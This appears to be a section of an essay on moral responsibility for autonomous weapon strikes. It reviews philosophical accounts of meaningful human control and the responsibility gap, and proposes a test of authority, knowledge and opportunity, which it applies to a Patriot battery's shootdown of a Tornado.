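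A government can give a family some of what they are owed without proving that any individual was at fault. It can explain what happened, admit that the strike was wrong and pay compensation. A control analysis is well suited to the explanation, provided the family can read it. The rule against blame has a drawback here when it means keeping the investigation confidential. Joan Piper, whose daughter died in the Black Hawk shootdown, learned at public hearings about a decision that the official report left out. Witnesses might have been franker in a purely confidential safety investigation, but she could not have attended it.

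Compensation also does not settle whether someone deserves punishment. If the brigade officer had ignored three warnings about fire engines, the families could accept the money and still reasonably object to his promotion.

### From shared control to shared responsibility

The worry about blame is older than the use of safety science in this field. *Does Terminator Have Rights?* (Robillard, 2025) summarizes the philosopher Rob Sparrow's "responsibility gap" argument. Sparrow argues that to wage war justly, we must be able to hold someone responsible for the enemy soldiers we kill. When an autonomous weapon does the killing, neither the programmer nor the commanding officer could fairly be held responsible, and the machine cannot be held responsible, so nobody is.

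Regan's Lieber Institute article offers a reply to Sparrow. Control is distributed among people involved at many points, none of whom can guarantee control of the whole system alone, so accountability can be distributed among them too, rather than placed entirely on one person. This reply is attractive because Sparrow's argument seems to consider people only one at a time.

The conclusion does not follow yet. The company's operator has a share of the control, since she can send an abort order, but blaming her for a dive that she had no time to stop would be unfair. And nobody at all had control over flights in snow. The inference needs a further premise:

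> Every part of the control belonged to someone who knew enough, and could do enough, to answer for it.

This premise may be true of some weapons and not others, and auditing a weapon for missing and ineffective controllers is a good way to check. The audit of the company's munition found both, so the premise is false in the fire engine case.

Regan's claim is more convincing if "accountability" means only a duty to explain one's conduct. A ministry can give that duty to as many people as it likes, and probably should. But after the strike, they might all explain their conduct well and the families would still not know who is morally responsible. Philosophers have made several proposals that could support the missing premise or replace it with one that is easier to satisfy.

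### Requiring one person who understands

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of individual moral responsibility. The theory holds that people are responsible for an action only if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia keeps him indoors while a stranger needs help outside fails the first requirement, because he sees the reason to help but cannot act on it. Someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin meets the second, because she chose to rely on the coin and so cannot blame it for the decision.

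Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon as part of the process through which people act, which gives them two conditions for meaningful human control:

- **Tracking:** the system, including its operators, responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

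They explain tracking with a program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. To track wolves, a program must also classify photographs correctly when the background changes. The company's software relied on outlines and ladders in the same way, so it failed the tracking condition long before it was used on a fire engine.

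A familiar example of tracing is a drunk driver who can no longer control the car. Her responsibility goes back to her choice to drink when she knew she would drive. Van den Hoven applies similar reasoning to pilots, who ought to check before a flight whether the cockpit will let them do what they may have to do. A pilot who neglects the check may be responsible for a later collision he could not avoid. If he reasonably relied on inspectors and engineers who did their work badly, responsibility may go back to them. Designers must not make the check unreasonably difficult. The company's operator could have asked how many seconds she would have to abort. If the manufacturer refused to tell her, she has a good excuse but the manufacturer does not.

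The conditions can reveal a responsibility gap that an organization chart would not show. Suppose the programmers know the weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but, because of poor training, overestimate what the weapon can do. No one both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap. They also accept that a system can meet both conditions and still do terrible things. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, which is part of why she is guilty.

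The main weakness of the tracing condition is that one person is enough to satisfy it. An army could train a single officer to understand the munition and accept blame for it, while the test engineer, the brigade and the ministry changed nothing. That may be better than having nobody responsible, but it does not distribute responsibility among the people who shared control. It could also leave the officer answering for failures that only others could have prevented.

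### Placing control in planning and design

*Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) adds military planning to this account. It uses a case from the researcher Merel Ekelhof in which a pilot bombs a military compound at night through cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, other people describe the target, supply its coordinates, estimate the danger to civilians, choose the bombs and aim points, and forecast the weather. The pilot cannot see the compound. Onboard systems confirm the location, the computer suggests when to release the bombs, and satellite signals guide them down.

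The pilot authorizes the weapon's release, but Umbrello thinks this is not sufficiently meaningful control, which seems right. The important decisions were made earlier, so control lies with the organization that planned the attack. An autonomous weapon that replaced the pilot would operate within the same plan.

Umbrello therefore wants control at two levels. Planners limit what the weapon may do in an operation, and engineers apply the tracking and tracing conditions when they design it. Planners must understand a weapon to judge whether it is suitable, and engineers must know the planners' intentions to build one that respects them, so Umbrello would put people who plan operations on design teams. If the weapon kills civilians, investigators can trace deaths within the expected number back to the planners who accepted that estimate. If it kills more than expected, they can ask whether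 the designers made it responsive enough to what the planners wanted.

But the example counts against the premise that Regan's inference needs. The pilot shares control but, on Umbrello's account, has very little of the autonomy that moral responsibility requires. The weather forecaster and the person who entered the coordinates could say much the same about themselves. Attributing control to the organization may describe air operations correctly, but because an army cannot feel guilt or go to prison, it may still leave the problem of many hands unsolved.

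The target in the example is also a building that planners chose in advance. The company's munition selects a vehicle after launch, so no briefing could have included an estimate for that fire engine. Umbrello acknowledges that changing situations are harder, especially for weapons on the ground, and that control through planning may not be enough in those situations.

### Holding people jointly responsible

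Miller addresses the problem of many hands more directly. In one example, a soldier sees a man digging and suspects that he is laying a bomb. Analysts in a drone crew study close-up video and confirm it, their commander gives the order, and an operator fires. They share the aim that the man should die if and only if they know he is laying a bomb, and each relies on the others to achieve it. Miller calls this a joint action, in which each person is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the death.

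There is no need to divide responsibility for the death into shares, which avoids the problem with the five officials. If they shared the aim of preventing targeting errors and knew that they depended on each other, each is answerable for all 309 additional errors. None can use the excuse that their lapse alone would have added only 4.8. Punishment can still vary, and Miller would usually make commanders liable for more than their subordinates. A whole unit might face criminal liability, potentially including members whose only fault was failing to stop or report the others.

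Miller also considers a weapon that faces a single attacker near civilians and acts too fast for anyone to make an informed decision to override it. Using it might sometimes be justified, and the commanders who jointly decided to deploy it are then responsible for the result. On that reasoning, the people who fielded a munition with no margin for an abort are to blame for the dive, not the infantry company's operator, who could not stop it.

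However, people are jointly responsible only for what they do toward a shared aim. The test engineer wanted the new software to pass its tests. The brigade officer wanted a search area with plenty of targets, and may never have heard of her. Wanting the munition to hit rocket launchers seems too broad to count as their shared aim, since the taxpayers wanted that too. Miller would give a share of responsibility to designers and manufacturers who knew of the risk. It is still hard to see a joint action behind the missing snow check, which nobody planned or even thought about.

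Miller proposes to fill such gaps by redesigning institutions. An army can create a post, or a joint duty for several posts, and whoever holds them then has moral responsibilities that did not exist before. The audit recommends the same change, and Miller adds a moral reason for it. The redesign can fill gaps for future strikes, but it cannot give anyone a duty they lacked at the time of a past strike.

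It also depends on armies enforcing the duties they create. Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, makes this point against a proposal that armies should use autonomous weapons only if somebody accepts responsibility in advance for what the weapons do. In a summary for Adam Mickiewicz University, Chomanski writes that philosophers have paid too little attention to how militaries actually assign responsibility and to their commanders' incentives. The Black Hawk shootdown led to only one court-martial, which ended in acquittal. This may reflect weak evidence as much as reluctance to punish. But anyone who proposes a new duty should also say who will enforce it and what that person could lose by doing so.

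### Setting limits before launch

Wood (2026) doubts that there is much of a responsibility gap. People can be responsible for weapons they cannot stop after launch, as they are for artillery shells and anti-tank mines. They exercise control beforehand by choosing the weapon, the place, the time and the target description. Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A competent user keeps it away from construction sites, or sends it out at night when the bulldozers are parked. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, the user took a known risk and is responsible for the result, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that may have civilians inside.

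Wood also rejects the tracking condition. A thermostat remains under its owner's control even when it lets the room get too cold for a sick visitor, although it cannot respond to the moral reason for more heat. The owner forgot to change the setting. Someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air also controls the rifle, but in a criminally careless way. These examples help distinguish losing control from using it badly. Someone with a weapon under control cannot escape blame by pointing out that the weapon is too crude to apply the laws of war.

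Wood's main distinction is between systems that extend a person's will and systems to which people hand over their will. A weapon belongs to the first kind if it destroys the tanks its user wanted to destroy in the area the user chose. Software that recommends targets can belong to the second if people come to trust its recommendations more than their own judgement. This reverses the usual ranking, in which a recommendation is safer than an autonomous weapon because a human makes the final decision. The reversal is plausible for the crews with 160 targets a shift, although Wood does not measure how often people defer to the software.

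The argument depends on competent users. Wood says that they must know a system well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. The company's operator and the brigade officer had read test results showing that the software recognized rocket launchers, and nobody had told them about ladders. They set limits in good faith, using a wrong process model that other people had given them. By Wood's standard they may not have controlled the munition, yet Wood concludes that all the outcomes are still the doing of the people whose will such systems extend. Wood's earlier article, *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), similarly maintains that one or more people will almost always be obviously responsible for the decision to deploy and for what follows. Somebody did decide to launch, but the families want to know whether that person should answer for a fault hidden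 in the test pictures.

Wood also assumes that everyone acts in good faith and that the weapon does not learn in the field. The first assumption excludes the commander who orders an attack on surrendered soldiers, though that case is easy to judge. The second is a sensible condition for using such a weapon at all, but someone has to enforce it, and a manufacturer's update between missions can change the weapon almost as much as learning would.

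### A test for a missing controller

None of these proposals makes the premise true of every weapon. Together they suggest what to look for when a necessary task belonged to nobody: a person who understood the danger, had the power to deal with it and could have done so earlier. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) goes further and argues that any accountability gap comes from a deliberate or negligent institutional choice, and not from the technology. That may often be right, but investigators should have to show it in each case. They can ask three things about everyone who might have created the missing task:

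1. **Authority:** Could this person have assigned the task or ordered someone else to?
2. **Knowledge:** Did this person know that the task was necessary and that nobody had it, or would a reasonable holder of the post have found out?
3. **Opportunity:** Did this person have the time and means to act before the loss?

Anyone who meets all three conditions has to answer for the gap, and deserves blame if they have no good explanation. The knowledge question also covers what a person should have known, so officials cannot protect themselves by not asking. Claiming that someone should have known requires evidence, such as an earlier incident or an unread report, because after a disaster almost everything looks as if someone should have known it.

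When one person has the knowledge and another has the authority, investigators should look to the lowest-ranking person with power over both and ask whether that person should have arranged for them to talk. If they reach the minister without finding anyone who meets the conditions, they should say that no individual is to blame. The state still owes the victims an explanation and compensation.

The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had no data link because the equipment had not arrived, so its battalion headquarters could not control it effectively. It may have been nobody's job to decide whether a battery without a link should be ready to fire, and how else to send it the codes and settings it needed. The public record supports only provisional answers about who should have assigned that job.

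| Candidate | Authority | Knowledge | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery crew | Probably not over whether the battery operated | They knew that they had no link | They could raise it by radio |
| Battalion headquarters | It could give the battery orders and new settings | It must have noticed that no data came from the battery | It could send instructions by voice through a neighbouring battery |
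| Land operations command | It could make a rule for all batteries | Unclear | Before the war and during it |
| Whoever shipped the equipment | Only over the shipment | Probably unaware that the battery was already operating | Perhaps by sending it earlier |
| Army leaders in the United States | They could make a rule for the whole Army | Exercises had shown that Mode 4 was unreliable, but they probably knew nothing about this battery | Years |

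Battalion headquarters comes closest to meeting all three conditions, so investigators should question its officers first. The officers might be able to justify letting the battery operate, because Iraq was firing ballistic missiles and switching the battery off could have exposed the troops it protected. They would find it harder to explain why nobody sent narrower criteria for recognizing a missile, which would have taken a radio call and some typing. If land operations command knew that some batteries might arrive without a link, it should also explain why it had no general rule for them.

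Even an officer who meets all three conditions may not be to blame for the two deaths. Loading the missing codes might have made no difference. Narrower criteria might have stopped the computer from classifying the aircraft as a missile, but nobody has published a test of this. The officer could still be blamed for leaving the crew to rely on one unreliable check, which would have been a serious failure even if every Tornado had landed safely.
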